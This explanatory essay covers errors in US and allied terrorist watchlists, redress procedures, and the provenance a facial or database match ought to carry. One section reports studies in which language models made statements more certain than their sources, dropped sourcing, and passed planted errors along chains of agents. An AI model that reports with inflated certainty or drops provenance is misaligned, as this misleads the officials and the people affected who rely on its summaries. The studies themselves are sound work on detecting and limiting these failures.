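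The FBI opens an investigation to find out whether a suspicion is justified, but the visa office treated the unresolved investigation as some evidence that it was.

The office's defence was that a revocation of this kind is provisional. In February another official told the US embassy in Malaysia that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", when the person applied for a new visa. The official guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for one. But after revoking her visa, the State Department entered a warning in CLASS for whoever handled her next application. A visa officer who found an FBI entry, a revocation and a State Department warning might take them as three separate reasons for suspicion, although all three came from one investigation.

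Ibrahim complained to the TSA and got a vague reply a year later, after she had sued. The Ninth Circuit reconstructed what had happened to her watchlist entries in the meantime.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | Officials take her off the Selectee List, although Kelley's form had not put her on it, and add her to the exports to Canada and Australia |
| February 2006 | An agent asks for her removal from every watchlist because the case is closed and there is no link to terrorism |
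| September 2006 | Officials remove her from the central database because she does not meet the standard |
| March 2007 | Officials put her back |
| May 2007 | Officials remove her again |
| October 2009 | Officials relist her under a secret exception to the standard, and export the entry only to CLASS and TECS |

The government never explained the exports to Canada and Australia or the March 2007 relisting. The judges could not tell from the evidence whether the 2006 and 2007 removals had reached all the other lists. Kelley did not learn that he had filled in the form backwards until lawyers questioned him in September 2013, more than eight years after the arrest.

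### What the court found and what it suspected

At the trial in December 2013, the government admitted that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security and that she was on the No Fly List because of human error. Alsup compared the entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away" and found that correcting the central database would not have automatically erased data already exported from it.

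Whether a deletion reaches a copy depends on how the export works. If the center sends its whole list each time and the recipient discards the old one, a deleted name disappears at the next update. If the center sends only the changes, each recipient has to receive and carry out a delete instruction. Suppose seven recipients each carry out 99% of these instructions, and their failures are independent. The chance that all seven delete a particular name is 0.99⁷, or about 93%, so about 7% of the people the center removes would stay on at least one list. Neither method would delete the State Department's own warning about the revoked visa.

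Alsup wrote that Kelley's mistake might have remained in CLASS and that there was reason to doubt whether officials had traced every copy, but he did not find that it had survived in another database. He described the red boarding pass, the revoked visa and the refused flight as suspicious, without deciding what had caused them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* says that the error spread through federal databases and caused the revocation, which is more than Alsup found.

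The error on the form may not have caused the revocation. If Kelley had filled in the form correctly, Ibrahim would have been on the State Department's own list and the FBI would still have been investigating her, so the visa office would probably have revoked her visa anyway. The office's decision to treat an investigation as evidence may have done her more lasting harm than the wrongly ticked boxes, and correcting the form could not undo it.

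In 2009 Ibrahim applied for a visa to attend her lawsuit. An official refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form. The government refused another application in 2013. Ibrahim traced these refusals to the 2004 error, which Alsup considered a reasonable mistake. He concluded that classified information had separately led to the refusals. The law has nine terrorism-related grounds for refusing a visa, and some do not require the applicant to be dangerous. One covers the spouse or child of somebody who is inadmissible. Alsup ordered the government to tell Ibrahim which ground it had used, but he could not review the refusals themselves.

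Ibrahim's adult daughter, a US citizen who was due to testify at the trial, could not board her flight from Malaysia. Alsup attributed this to another government error, which officials quickly corrected.

The judge ordered the government to search ten named lists and databases for Ibrahim. Officials had to delete any trace of Kelley's nomination or add a correction in the same paragraph, and then describe under oath what they had done with each list. Putting the correction beside the error matters because an official may read only that paragraph.

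Alsup accepted that the government cannot warn everybody it puts on a watchlist, since a warning would help real terrorists. He held that a person's right to a remedy begins when the listing causes concrete harm that a court can review. This is a sensible limit on secrecy in most cases, but it leaves officials to find any mistakes before then. Here, the agent who could have recognised the mistake at a glance didn't see it for years.

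### The Arar case

Alsup could order American agencies to clean up the files they used to send names to Canada and Australia, but he could not order either country to delete what it had received. During the lawsuit, the U.S. government refused to explain how those countries used the information.

In Maher Arar's case, the information went from Canada to the United States. Arar, an engineer with Canadian and Syrian citizenship, came to the attention of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in October 2001, when he met a man they were investigating at a café in Ottawa. The RCMP considered him a person of interest, not a suspect. But when they asked US customs to watch for Arar and his wife, they described the couple as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Justice Dennis O'Connor, who investigated the case for a Canadian commission of inquiry that reported in 2006, found no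 basis for that description.

The investigators later gave US agencies their entire case database on compact discs, without checking that the files were relevant and reliable. They did not attach the caveats that RCMP policy required. A caveat is a written condition on shared information, such as a requirement to ask the originator before passing it on or using it in a legal proceeding. The Canadians also mistakenly told the Americans that Arar had been in the Washington area on 11 September 2001, when he had been in San Diego, and that he had refused an interview, when he had agreed to one with conditions.

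On 26 September 2002, US officials detained Arar at a New York airport while he was changing planes on his way home. During his detention, the RCMP told the FBI that it could not link him to al-Qaeda, but this did not remove the label it had supplied a year earlier. In October the Americans flew him to Jordan, and from there he was taken to Syria, where officials tortured him and held him for almost a year.

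O'Connor found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or was a threat to Canada. The US government declined to take part in the inquiry, so he could not be certain why it sent Arar to Syria, but he concluded that American officials had very likely relied on RCMP information when they made that decision. He found no evidence that Canadian officials had joined in it.

Caveats might have helped by requiring the Americans to ask before they used Canadian information to deport him. The RCMP could then have said how little they knew. But an ally can ignore a caveat, and a caveat doesn't correct false information. O'Connor therefore recommended that the RCMP always attach caveats and also check information for relevance, reliability and accuracy before sharing it. He also wanted Canada to correct errors with the agencies that had received them, and to object formally when an ally misused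 Canadian information.

Canada took Arar off its own border lookouts and asked the United States to do the same. In January 2007 the US attorney general and homeland security secretary refused, saying they had information about him that was independent of Canada's. Stockwell Day, the Canadian public safety minister, had seen the American material and said it did not justify keeping Arar on the list. The same month, Canada apologised to Arar and paid him C$10.5 million.

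The American claim may have been true, in which case withdrawing the Canadian information would not have settled the matter. But US agencies had held the RCMP's files for years, and some of their later suspicions could have been based on them. To find out, someone would have had to trace each piece of American evidence to its origin, and the evidence was secret.

Sharing between states has grown since then. In 2017 the UN Security Council required member states to develop watchlists of known and suspected terrorists, and called on them to share more data. Statewatch, which campaigns against such systems, objects that states have never agreed on a definition of a terrorist. Niger's military government, for example, set up a terrorism database in 2024 and then revoked the nationality of nine politicians from the government it had overthrown. A country that imports another state's list also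 imports that state's standard for suspicion. The classified US database accepts information from foreign governments, so the US could also share an entry with an ally and later receive it back as what looks like a foreign report.

### How accurate the list has been

The best public measurements of the central watchlist are old. In 2005 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credited the center with becoming the single point of contact for police, but found it had not ensured that its data was complete and accurate. In a second audit in 2007, whose results Alsup quoted, auditors examined 105 records and found that 38% had errors or inconsistencies that the center's own quality checks had missed. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 29% and 47%.

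Such an error could be an inconsistent date of birth rather than the listing of the wrong person, although an inconsistent date can also cause a false match at an airport. The database was growing by more than 20,000 records a month. If new records were no better than those in the sample, about 7,600 of them were faulty each month.

The center was also reviewing the No Fly List. The review started in July 2006 with 71,872 records, and by January 2007 the government had decided to keep only 34,230. The other 52% were stopping people from flying, or could have been, when the government no longer thought they should. Those records were not necessarily all mistakes, since the reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard.

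The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) examined the first step, nomination to the list. Courthouse News (2009) reports that 35% of 68,669 entries, or about 24,000, rested on outdated information. When an entry needed changing, the FBI failed to change it 67% of the time. When it should have removed someone, it failed to do so 8% of the time, and it kept one person on the list five years too long.

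The FBI had also left suspects off the list by not nominating 15% of the subjects of the terrorism investigations in the sample. JURIST's *FBI failing to maintain accurate terrorist watchlist* (2009) adds that several people whose names matched missing or late entries tried to cross the US border before those names were listed. Adding names more freely would have reduced these omissions, but it would not have removed people who should already have been taken off the list.

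The 2009 audit found the failures in the FBI's handling of its own cases, before information reached the center. This was a bigger problem than slow computers. The center updated the consolidated list every day, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008), but a daily update could not remove someone if no agent had reported the case closed.

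By 2014 the FBI had improved. An audit that year found no subjects it had failed to nominate, according to Courthouse News, but removing some people still took about 78 days. The auditors blamed "redundant and inefficient processes" at headquarters. If 5,000 people a year waited that long, the list would at any given time include about 1,070 people whom the FBI had already decided to remove.

Today, analysts vet each nomination before the center reviews it, and the center regularly checks the quality of its existing data. These are real safeguards, but having a review does not show how many errors it catches, as the 38% in the 2007 sample demonstrated. The Oversight Board's 2025 report recommended several further measures to improve the system's integrity, and Just Security argued that the findings called for a major overhaul. The Board has since lost most of its capacity for independent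 review. By April 2026 it had one member, and critics refused to accept that member's report on a different surveillance programme as the Board's work, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

Checking the central database also cannot show whether the copies match it. Auditors could test this by searching for a random sample of people the center has removed in every system that received their entries. They would need to search visa files and officials' notes as well as the lists, and get an ally's consent before searching its databases.

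## What redress can and cannot repair

Redress is a procedure that lets an affected person have a match or listing reviewed. If the review finds a mistake, officials can make an exception for that person, correct the record, or correct it and every copy.

Suppose an analyst confuses Daniel Reyes, a teacher in Ohio, with a terrorism suspect of the same name, and enters Daniel's birth date in the suspect's watchlist record. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025, lists such mistakes among the reasons innocent people have trouble when they travel. Daniel complains after an airport search, and TSA, the airport security agency, puts him on its Cleared List so that its screening no longer matches him to the suspect. Customs and Border Protection uses a separate override record to keep its officers from sending him for extra inspection.

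Neither exception changes the suspect's record. If an officer stops Daniel for speeding and searches the FBI's NCIC database, his name and birth date still produce an alert. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security also keeps a synchronised copy of the watchlist, and information from that copy goes to fusion centers, the state offices that pool intelligence about threats.

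If an analyst deletes the birth date from the central record, the copies that update automatically should soon be right as well. Someone would still have to find and correct any saved copies and officials' notes, as a judge ordered US agencies to do with their records of Rahinah Ibrahim.

An exception is sometimes the right remedy. If the suspect shares Daniel's name and birth date, the record is accurate and there is nothing to delete. Even then, adding something that tells the two men apart, such as the suspect's fingerprints, would be better because every recipient would get it. Europe's Schengen Information System has a feature like this for people whose identity a suspect has misused. With the victim's consent, the country that entered the alert can add the victim's details to it, so any officer who finds the alert can see that there are two people. However, the victim has to let police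 across Europe see those details.

### How DHS TRIP handles a complaint

US law requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to offer a "timely and fair process" to travellers whom it has wrongly identified as threats. The department does this through the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which opened in February 2007. According to DHS's *Information Collection Supporting Statement* for the programme's forms, travellers, including foreigners, apply by describing what happened on a form and sending a copy of a passport or another identity document.

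Ten TSA employees process about 26,000 requests a year, or 48 minutes of staff time per request. They pass complaints to the agencies concerned. A complaint that may involve the watchlist goes to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which consults other agencies that hold information about the person.

The traveller eventually gets a letter. It may say that officials have made any necessary changes to their records, and it may include a seven-digit redress number, which helps only if the traveller remembers to enter it when buying airline tickets. The letter usually doesn't say whether the person was on the watchlist.

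US citizens and permanent residents whom an airline refuses to board because they are on the No Fly List can also ask the government to confirm that they are on it and, where possible, to explain why. They can then send evidence in reply, and the head of TSA can keep them on the list, remove them, move them to a less restrictive one or send the case back to the center. Between December 2021 and September 2023, nine people asked for this information. By the end of that period, officials had moved one to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open. One appeal reached the head of TSA and ended without a removal.

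DHS TRIP deals only with travel. Just Security points out that people can't use the program when their bank accounts are frozen because of a listing, as several people say has happened to them.

### The outcomes of 289 complaints

US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Most were unrelated to the watchlist. Some came from travellers who had been picked at random for extra screening. GAO found that 289 inquiries, or 1.5%, came from people who were on the list or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it.

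| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Misidentified, and never on the watchlist | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 misidentified people, 268 of those who complained were on the watchlist, and officials removed a third of them. That is a high proportion, given that the center is supposed to review the Americans on the list regularly. Some of those removed may have belonged on the list when they were added, and officials may have removed them because their circumstances had changed. A "no change" result is just as hard to interpret, because the reviewers may have relied on the same mistaken file as the official who nominated the person.

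The figures also leave out everyone who didn't complain. Just under 6,000 Americans were on the watchlist, and only about one in 20 complained during these 22 months. If a third of the other 5,700 also didn't belong on the list, about 1,900 people should have been removed but hadn't complained. But people who know they have done nothing wrong may be more likely to complain. If the share among the others were a tenth as high, the number would be 190. Complaints alone can't show which figure is closer. The center could find out by giving a random sample of listed people the same review that a complaint would trigger.

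Misidentifications are much more common than 21 complaints would suggest. 40% of the people officials initially flag as possible watchlist matches turn out to be somebody else, according to figures from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that Just Security cites. Many of them probably get through after a short delay and never learn why officials stopped them.

GAO's figures don't cover foreigners, who make up nearly all of the watchlist. Americans sent about 11,000 inquiries a year, so if the current total is 26,000, more than half may now come from foreigners.

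### Recommendations and action since

GAO made 24 recommendations in a restricted report in March 2025, and 23 of them were still open that August. Several concern delay. The agencies had no overall time limit for handling a watchlist complaint, and GAO recommended that they agree on one. It also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of Americans every year and set time limits for changing or removing their records.

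GAO also found that a successful appeal might not lead to a review of the watchlist entry. A port worker who loses a security credential because of a listing can appeal to the agency that withdrew the credential, but might win it back and still be on the list. GAO told the Threat Screening Center to create procedures for getting updated information from the agencies behind the listing when someone appeals, and for reviewing the listing if that information has changed.

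In its January 2025 report, the Oversight Board recommended that the government tell Americans on the Selectee List that they are on it if they complain after repeated extra screening. It also suggested letting lawyers with security clearance see the secret evidence against their clients. Board member Travis LeBlanc wanted to extend redress to citizens of other countries, including close allies. President Trump dismissed LeBlanc and the other Democratic members within days of the report.

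Little of what agencies have done since then affects who is on the list. The one recommendation that GAO had closed by August 2025 required Homeland Security's intelligence office to monitor how quickly it handles complaints. The National Counterterrorism Center said it was working with other agencies to make redress faster. TSA added questions and space for comments to its two customer satisfaction surveys. DHS expects about a tenth of applicants to answer each survey. Their responses could reveal long delays or confusing letters, but people who don't know whether they are on the watchlist can't report that the review reached the wrong conclusion.

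A congressional bill from August 2025 would make Homeland Security check each of its watchlist nominations for errors before sending it, audit a random sample every month, and quickly notify the two centers when it corrects or retracts a nomination, according to LegisTrack's *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act*. The bill would not cover nominations by the FBI, which made the mistake in Ibrahim's case. A bill from March 2026 would require written explanations and updates every 30 days, but only for people who lose or can't get membership of a trusted traveller scheme, according to congress.wiki.

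### Quiet removal and the Fikre case

A lawsuit can prompt a faster review than an ordinary complaint. GAO reports that if someone who has complained to DHS TRIP about a watchlist problem also sues, the Threat Screening Center gives the agencies involved ten days to send any information that might change the person's status. The government may then remove the person from the watchlist and ask the court to dismiss the case because there is nothing left to decide.

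The government tried this with Yonas Fikre, a US citizen who had lived in Portland, Oregon. Fikre says FBI agents met him at the US embassy in Sudan in 2010, told him he was on the No Fly List, and offered to remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused. He also says the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him. He sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 without giving a reason, and an official later declared that Fikre would not be put back on it "based on the currently available information".

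Courts normally dismiss a case as moot when they can no longer do anything useful for the person who brought it. But a defendant who could end a case just by stopping the challenged conduct could resume it after the dismissal. The defendant therefore has to show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to happen again.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had not shown that it was unlikely to put Fikre back on the No Fly List. The government's declaration that it would not relist him was based only on what it knew at the time. If he had been listed for attending a particular mosque, he could return there and be listed again. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, added that the government might be able to prove this without disclosing classified information.

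The ruling, which came after 11 years of litigation, allowed Fikre's suit to continue but didn't decide whether the original listing was lawful. The same reasoning applies to removals outside court. Officials can relist someone, as they did Ibrahim twice, and a person who doesn't know why they were listed can't tell what might get them listed again.

### Interpol's files and Schengen alerts

Interpol passes police information among its 196 member countries. A country that wants someone arrested can ask Interpol to publish a red notice, a request to police elsewhere to find the person and hold them for extradition. The person can complain to an independent body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. The Commission's decisions are binding, and it can order Interpol to delete a notice that is inaccurate or politically motivated.

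In the Schengen system, a person can ask any participating country whether there is an alert on them and request that it be corrected or deleted. If that country did not enter the alert, it must forward the request to the one that did. If the request does not succeed, the person can go to a data protection authority or to court, and the other countries must respect the court's final decision.

| | DHS TRIP | Interpol's Commission | Schengen Information System |
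|---|---|---|---|
| Can people learn whether there is an entry on them? | Usually only Americans on the No Fly List who have been refused boarding | Often, unless the country that supplied the data objects | Usually, with exceptions for security and investigations |
| Who decides? | The government agencies responsible for the list | A commission independent of the police who supplied the data | The country that entered the alert, subject to the courts |
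| Time limit | No overall limit when GAO reported | Four months for access and nine for correction or deletion | Normally one month for a reply |
| What does a correction change directly? | The watchlist or one agency's screening | Interpol's own files | The central database, which should then update national copies |

The Commission is more independent than DHS TRIP, but its decisions don't reach as far. Interpol can delete a notice from its own files and tell members to do the same, but it can't delete the copies in their national databases. In May 2018, Spanish police briefly detained the financier Bill Browder, a prominent critic of the Russian government, on a Russian warrant. They released him after finding that the warrant was no longer valid, and Interpol said he was not wanted through its channels. An old entry in a Spanish database would explain why the police detained him anyway.

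Even a prompt deletion can come too late. Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer from Bahrain, was living in Australia as a refugee when he flew to Thailand on his honeymoon in November 2018. Thai police arrested him because of a red notice Bahrain had requested. Interpol, whose policy forbids notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled, cancelled this one within days. By then Thailand was handling Bahrain's extradition request, and it held him until February 2019.

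### Does secrecy defeat redress?

Critics of the American system argue that a review can't work properly if the person doesn't know what it is about. Their reasoning runs like this:

1. People can disprove an accusation only if they know what it is.
2. The government rarely tells people whether they are on the watchlist, and even more rarely why.
3. Reviewers therefore hear mainly from the agencies that supplied the accusation.
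4. Some errors are obvious to the person concerned but invisible to those agencies.
5. A secret review will therefore leave many of those errors in place.

The first step is too strong for cases of mistaken identity, since Daniel can send his passport without knowing anything about the suspect. It is much more convincing when the file is about the right person but contains a false claim. If an informant says that Daniel attended a meeting in Karachi on 3 May, a classroom of pupils may have seen him in Ohio that day, but he won't think to mention them unless somebody tells him the date.

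The third step also needs qualifying, because a second look at the file can help even when the person has little to add. Officials removed 88 people after complaints to DHS TRIP, usually without telling them what the evidence was. Secret reviews are therefore worth having, but they are least likely to catch the errors in step 4.

The government replies that notice would warn real suspects, who could then destroy evidence, change their plans or work out who had informed on them. A terrorist group could also have all its members apply for redress and then choose one who was not on the list to carry out an attack. The complaint figures partly support this reply. Only about 1.3% of the Americans who complained were on the watchlist, so a suspect searched once at an airport has little reason to think the government is watching, but an official answer would tell them whether it is.

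The doubt shrinks anyway if the searches continue. Suppose random screening picks 5% of passengers on each trip, while a listed person is searched every time. About one American in 55,000 is on the watchlist. Someone searched on three trips in a row would have about a 13% chance of being listed, rising to 74% after four trips and 98% after five. A person with a listed namesake might also be searched every time, so the real chances are lower. Still, each search reduces what the government gains by staying silent, which is a good argument for the Board's proposal on the Selectee List. Confirming that someone is listed also reveals much less than explaining why.

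Governments and courts have tried several compromises. One is to give the person a summary that leaves out sources and methods. The American process for the No Fly List does this where possible. The government introduced it in 2015, after a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the previous process, which told people almost nothing, was unconstitutional. An appeals court upheld the new version in 2019. Daniel could do very little with a summary that contained only the phrase "associated with extremists". Including the date in Karachi might allow him to clear his name, but it might also expose the informant.

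Another compromise is to show the evidence to a lawyer with security clearance. Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, since the late 1990s. They can challenge secret evidence in a closed hearing, but once they have seen it they generally need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. An advocate could therefore read about the meeting in Karachi and be unable to ask Daniel where he was. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that people detained as suspected terrorists must at least learn enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions.

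In an independent review, someone with no stake in the original decision can examine the secret file. The United Nations has an Ombudsperson for people it has put on a sanctions list over links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the person and recommends whether to remove them from the list. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless all 15 members of the responsible committee reject it within 60 days or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. The Ombudsperson depends on governments to share their secret evidence, and a country can keep someone on its own list after the UN has taken them off.

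## The provenance a match should carry

Provenance is the recorded history of a match: its source data, method, score, date, reviewers and recipients. An independent reviewer who opens a secret file, or an official who receives a match from another institution, needs this history to test the match. *PROV-DM*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance more broadly. Its definition covers any piece of data or any object, and includes the people and activities that produced it, so that others can judge how far to trust it.

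An audit log covers what people did inside one system, such as who opened a file and when, while provenance follows a claim from one system to the next. An auditor might learn from the log that an officer read a woman's file at 10.05, but not that the file's mention of a theft came from another police force's face search.

Recording a match's provenance does not make the match accurate. The FBI could have documented every step of its comparison in the Mayfield case and still been wrong. But a list of the features its examiners relied on would have given the Spanish police something specific to dispute.

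### One match in five steps

Suppose a passenger films a woman taking a bag at a railway station on 4 May and sends the video to the transport police through a messaging app. The app compresses the video, which removes some detail, and the police file it under 6 May, the day they received it, rather than the day it was filmed.

The police take a still from the video and use a vendor's software to search two million custody photographs. Three people score above the threshold of 0.80: Clara Novak at 0.83, and two others at 0.82 and 0.81. An examiner considers Clara a possible match and forwards her name, but the scores, the threshold and the other two names stay in the vendor's system.

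Next, a data-fusion tool, which gathers records from several databases into one profile per person, links Clara to the theft. The tool has no field for uncertainty, so this link looks the same as the one between Clara and her car, which comes from a registration document.

A language model then summarises the profile for other agencies. It writes that police have identified Clara as a suspect and that her records also connect her to the incident. Both statements come from the same search, but they read like two pieces of evidence.

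Finally, an airport official deciding whether to renew Clara's security pass writes "theft suspect, May 2026" in her file and deletes the summary. If Clara appeals, the next official will see only those four words and have no way of knowing that they came from a compressed phone video.

Police may soon use language models in this way. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to such models within five years, and says that many are already at the trial or proof-of-concept stage. The tasks include summarising reports and finding passages in different witness statements that corroborate one another. One risk it describes is that a model adds something to a witness statement, making a weak case look strong enough to charge somebody.

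### What language models lose

Language models often change how certain a statement sounds when they reword it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether the certainty had changed. It changed most often when models rewrote scientific findings as news, in up to 75% of sentences. Most models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain.

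Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one rewording and 40% after five. Instructions to preserve certainty helped with the scientific sentences, but the certainty of about 40% still changed, going down roughly as often as up. An analyst who reads only the summary can't tell which sentences changed. *Where did you get that?* (2025) examines summaries written for analysts, including one that changed "likely" to "very likely".

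Models can also write reports that look complete but omit where the information came from. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 machine-written reports on five disasters with 121 by humanitarian organisations. For one cyclone, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as well as the human ones. But across all five disasters, the machine reports were worse at giving their date, issuing body and authority, whichever model did the scoring. The models had worked from social media posts, which lacked much of this information, so better models alone might not have fixed the problem.

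Errors also become harder to spot as AI agents, each doing part of a task, work on one another's output. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in the first step of a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A model that looked for suspicious claims without access to the source documents caught 72% of the errors at the first step and 51% in the finished reports. By then, other agents had used the figures in calculations and written explanations for them.

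Checking the figures against the sources only at the end left 58% of the errors in place, while checking at every handoff left 16%. Part of this difference is because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it found. A similar check could compare Clara's summary with the software's original output and restore the word "possible", but it couldn't establish whether she took the bag.

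Passing on provenance can prevent much of the loss. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims with no clear evidence for or against them through chains of five small open models. Each model had to write a "verified" summary for the next without any means of verifying it. When five different models passed on only text, 31% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end, compared with 96% when the models also passed on a record of each claim's source, evidence and unsupported status.

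The models preserved the record itself less reliably. The fourth model in the chain kept all of it only 65% of the time. The fifth scored almost 100%, but Cao and Dou graded each model only on whether it kept the information it received, so this doesn't mean the record survived the whole chain. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the record helped. Giving the claim its own field may simply have encouraged the models to copy it.

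Labelling a claim's sourcing can keep later steps from presenting a weak claim as established. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) used 100 invented claims, each repeated on several web pages that all went back to one weak source. When asked about the sourcing directly, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recognised the problem in 97 cases. But when it wrote a briefing and the next step answered from that briefing alone, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label for the sourcing to the briefing cut this to three.

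Models follow wrong labels as readily as correct ones. In another test, a deliberately poor labeller marked 41 of the weak claims as independently supported, and four models answered from its labels. They presented the claims as established in 159 of 164 answers, but never did so when the labels were right. All four were older OpenAI models, and each handoff contained a single claim, so newer models summarising a whole police file might do better or worse. The strongest models in the study seldom presented weak claims as established when they read the pages themselves.

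### The fields a recipient needs

The cases of mistaken identity suggest ten things that should travel with every match.

| Field | A failure it could have exposed |
|---|---|
| Image used and its date | Fargo police thought that West Fargo had searched with the bank video as well as the fake ID |
| Originator | Detectives received Kimberlee Williams's name without learning who had run the search |
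| Software and version | The Police National Database was running an old version of Cognitec's software |
| Score and threshold | Immigration agents in Oregon got a woman's name with no score |
| Gallery searched | The FBI's files contained a near-double of the Madrid fingerprint, but not the man who had left it |
| Rank and rival candidates | The examiner in Robert Williams's case chose the candidate ranked ninth |
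| Human checks | The second examiner in the Mayfield case knew the first one's answer |
| Expiry date | Police arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant that a court had recalled five months earlier |
| Permitted uses | Canadian police sent their files on Maher Arar without conditions |
| Identifier shared by all reports from one source | Three warnings about Rahinah Ibrahim could look like separate suspicions, although all came from one investigation |

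An agency that can send only two of these should send the originator and the identifier, because the recipient can use them to ask for the rest. This works only if someone answers the request. American police, for example, must respond within ten minutes when another force urgently needs to confirm a warrant.

Without the fields, the message about Clara might be a single sentence:

> Facial recognition has identified Clara Novak, born 12 June 1991, as the suspect in a bag theft at Central Station.

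With them, it would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Clara Novak, born 12 June 1991, is a possible match for the woman in the video |
| Images | Still from a compressed phone video, 4 May 2026, face partly turned away; custody photograph, 9 March 2017 |
| Originator | Transport police, face search unit, with a phone number |
| Software | Product name, version 4.2 |
| Score and threshold | 0.83; the system reports scores above 0.80 |
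| Gallery | Two million custody photographs |
| Rank and rivals | First of three people; the others scored 0.82 and 0.81 |
| Human checks | One examiner, who had seen the scores, judged the match possible; nobody has checked where Novak was on 4 May |
| Expiry | 4 August 2026, unless the originator renews it |
| Permitted uses | A lead in the theft investigation only; ask the originator before any other use |
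| Source identifier | TP-1182-M1; keep this on every report that uses the match |

The second message makes the case against Clara look much weaker. At most one of the three candidates can be the woman in the video, so if they are about equally likely, the chance that it is Clara is no more than one in three. Her photograph is also nine years old. The pass office would also learn from the message that it shouldn't use the match without asking the police.

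### Grading sources and information

Intelligence agencies and police forces already attach a brief form of provenance to their reports. In the system used across NATO, a letter from A to F rates how reliable the source is, and a number from 1 to 6 rates how credible the information is. A1 means the source is completely reliable and other sources confirm the information. F6 means the analyst can't judge the source or the information.

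British police rate sources as reliable, untested or not reliable. They grade the information itself from A to E, which separates what the source knows directly from what it heard from someone else. A third code shows whether the recipient may share the report freely or only under certain conditions.

Rating the source and the information separately helps because a reliable source can pass on false information. The transport police know directly only that the software returned Clara's name, not that she took the bag. But if they have an excellent record, a careless analyst might give the match the top grade for both source and information, because the police ran the search themselves.

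The grades are too brief to replace the ten fields. A recipient who sees a grade of B3 can't tell whether the doubt concerns the photograph, the software or the examiner. An analyst can also give too high a grade by mistaking a repeated report for independent confirmation, which NATO's best grade for information requires.

### Tracing everything that depends on a match

To trace what happened to a match, agencies need a common way to describe how one record led to another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published one, called PROV, on 30 April 2013. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data, says PROV's uses include scientific reproducibility, audit trails and regulatory compliance.

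PROV describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a photograph, a match or a report. An activity, such as a search, uses some entities and generates others. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for what happened. PROV also records derivation, meaning that one entity came from another.

In Clara's case, the video still and the custody photograph are entities. The search is an activity that used both and generated the match, and the transport police are the responsible agent. The link in the profile derives from the match, the summary from the profile, and the pass office's note from the summary.

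If the police withdraw the match, a program can use these derivations to find everything that came from it. The program finds the records derived directly from the match, then the records derived from those, and continues until it finds nothing new. Here it would find the profile link, the summary and the note. If a border agency had also used the summary to issue an alert, the program would find the alert too. Whether each institution must then correct its record is a separate legal question.

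Some of these records may still be justified. Suppose the border alert also relied on a witness who picked Clara from a photo line-up. Somebody would have to check whether the police had put her in the line-up only because of the match. If so, the false match had helped determine which pictures the witness saw, as happened in the Woodruff case.

An official can also trace reports backwards and see that two reports about Clara are one piece of evidence if both lead to TP-1182-M1.

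A match can influence an investigation even when later findings don't derive from it. The fingerprint prompted FBI agents to look into Brandon Mayfield's life, but what they learned about him did not derive from the fingerprint. PROV can record this kind of influence too, because its notation, W3C's *PROV-N*, has separate relations for an activity that starts another and for one that passes information to another.

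The main weakness is that a single missing step hides everything after it. If five institutions each record the source of their information 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance of an unbroken chain is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A phone call or an emailed spreadsheet can easily break the chain. AI agents make tracing harder because they paraphrase, combine and compress what they read. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, concludes that reliably tracking individual claims through long tasks remains an open problem.

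### Using match quality in later analysis

The best evidence that passing on information about match quality helps comes from statistics, where researchers often receive linked records without knowing which links are false. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (Bukke and Slawski, 2025) tests a method that estimates how likely each link is to be wrong and gives doubtful links less weight.

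In one simulation, the true average difference between two groups was 2, about 22% of the links were false, and false links were more common in one group than the other.

| Analysis | Average estimate (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| Ignore false links | 1.70 |
| Adjust for them without link scores | 1.81 |
| Adjust using link scores | 1.88 |
| Use link scores and each person's group to predict false links | 1.89 |
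| Use both, and allow false links to have different outcomes from the rest of the data | 2.00 |

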